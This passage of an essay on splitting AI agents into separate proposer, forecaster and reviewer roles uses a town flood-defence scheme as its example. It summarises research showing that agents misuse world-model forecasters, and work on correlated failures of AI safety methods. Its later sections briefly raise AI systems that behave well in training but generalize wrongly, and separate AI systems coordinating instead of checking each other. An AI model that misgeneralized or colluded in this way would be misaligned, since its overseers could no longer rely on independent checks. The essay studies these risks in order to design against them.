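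According to the essay, worries about correlated failure, among other things, may slow the adoption of agents, but the pressure to adopt them will probably continue. A town can work out when dividing the jobs is worth the cost. If the procedure costs 200,000 and could prevent a 6 million mistake (the difference between the pumps and the upstream scheme), it is worth paying for if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of preventing that mistake. For decisions that involve little money and are easy to reverse, an undivided system may well be the better choice.

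### Good forecasts, badly used

A separate forecaster is useful only if the rest of the system can use its forecasts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this ability in nine models that can process images, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes to their targets. Before each move, the model could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the forecasts were accurate.

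Access to this forecaster lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly raised two. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the forecaster | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
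| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Performance fell even further when the instructions required the models to simulate each action before taking it. Models often simulated and planned repeatedly without making progress. Success was lower when models used more simulations, though this may be partly because they used more on tasks that were already difficult for them.

Part of the loss may also come from the rules of the test. In the paper's pseudocode, each simulated action uses up one of a limited number of steps, so a model that simulates often has fewer real moves left. The models tested are no longer recent, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

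In a second set of tests, the models answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show them a scene they described. Access to the generator made almost no difference to their accuracy. Qian and colleagues found that models often used it to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible scene that matched it. A separate forecaster can therefore still repeat the proposer's error, because the proposer writes the question. If the adviser asks another model to "describe the town after thirty years with low-maintenance pumps", that model will probably describe pumps that work reliably.

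Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent propose several hypotheses, simulate each one and choose the one that best fits what it observes. They also suggest separate components for deciding when to simulate and for interpreting the results. The flood procedure goes further and takes these decisions away from the proposer, because the forecasters answer the same questions about every scheme. The agents that Ashok and colleagues tested similarly had a forecast for each of five candidate actions, and the strongest of them gained a little from a well-trained forecaster. Qian and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against letting the agent decide when and how to use forecasts than against using separate forecasters.

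### Weaker judges and shared failures

The most accurate models tend to make similar errors, so a council that wants a reviewer with independent errors may have to accept a weaker one. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that doing so is often worthwhile. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

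For two reviewers, the formula for checks that miss the same flaw shows how much weakness the council can tolerate. In this example, the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws.

| Second reviewer | Misses on its own | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, but similar | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Weaker, but independent | 40% | 0 | 8% |
| Weaker and slightly similar | 40% | 0.2 | 12% |

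The weaker reviewer is the better choice only if the correlation between its errors and the first reviewer's stays below about 0.2. A weaker reviewer may also reject more sound plans. Suppose a plan needs both approvals, the first reviewer approves 95% of sound plans, and the two reviewers' mistakes on sound plans are independent. With an equally good second reviewer, 90% of sound plans would pass. With one that approves only 80% of them, 76% would pass. The council can limit this loss by treating a rejection as a reason to investigate rather than as a veto.

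Safeguards that look different can still fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai examined whether each of seven AI safety methods could fail under each of seven conditions. They judged training on human feedback vulnerable to five of the conditions, and training on AI feedback vulnerable to those five and one more. In their assessment, every method except Scientist AI could fail if an AI system behaves well in training but generalizes incorrectly to new situations. They reached these judgments by argument, not experiment, and describe them as exploratory.

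In their comparison, Scientist AI's main weakness is its lower capability. They expect it to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason to use something else. They suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop it because they face less competitive pressure. Another objection is that separate AI systems might coordinate instead of checking each other, although Drexler argues that this would require unusual and fragile conditions.

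The flood procedure also has shared weaknesses. The proposers, forecasters and council may all rely on the same river gauge, and if it reads too low, every scheme will be too small, even if the parties are otherwise independent. The council could look for such weaknesses by listing everything that more than one party uses, such as the gauge, the maps and the clerk's descriptions, and checking each item against a second source.
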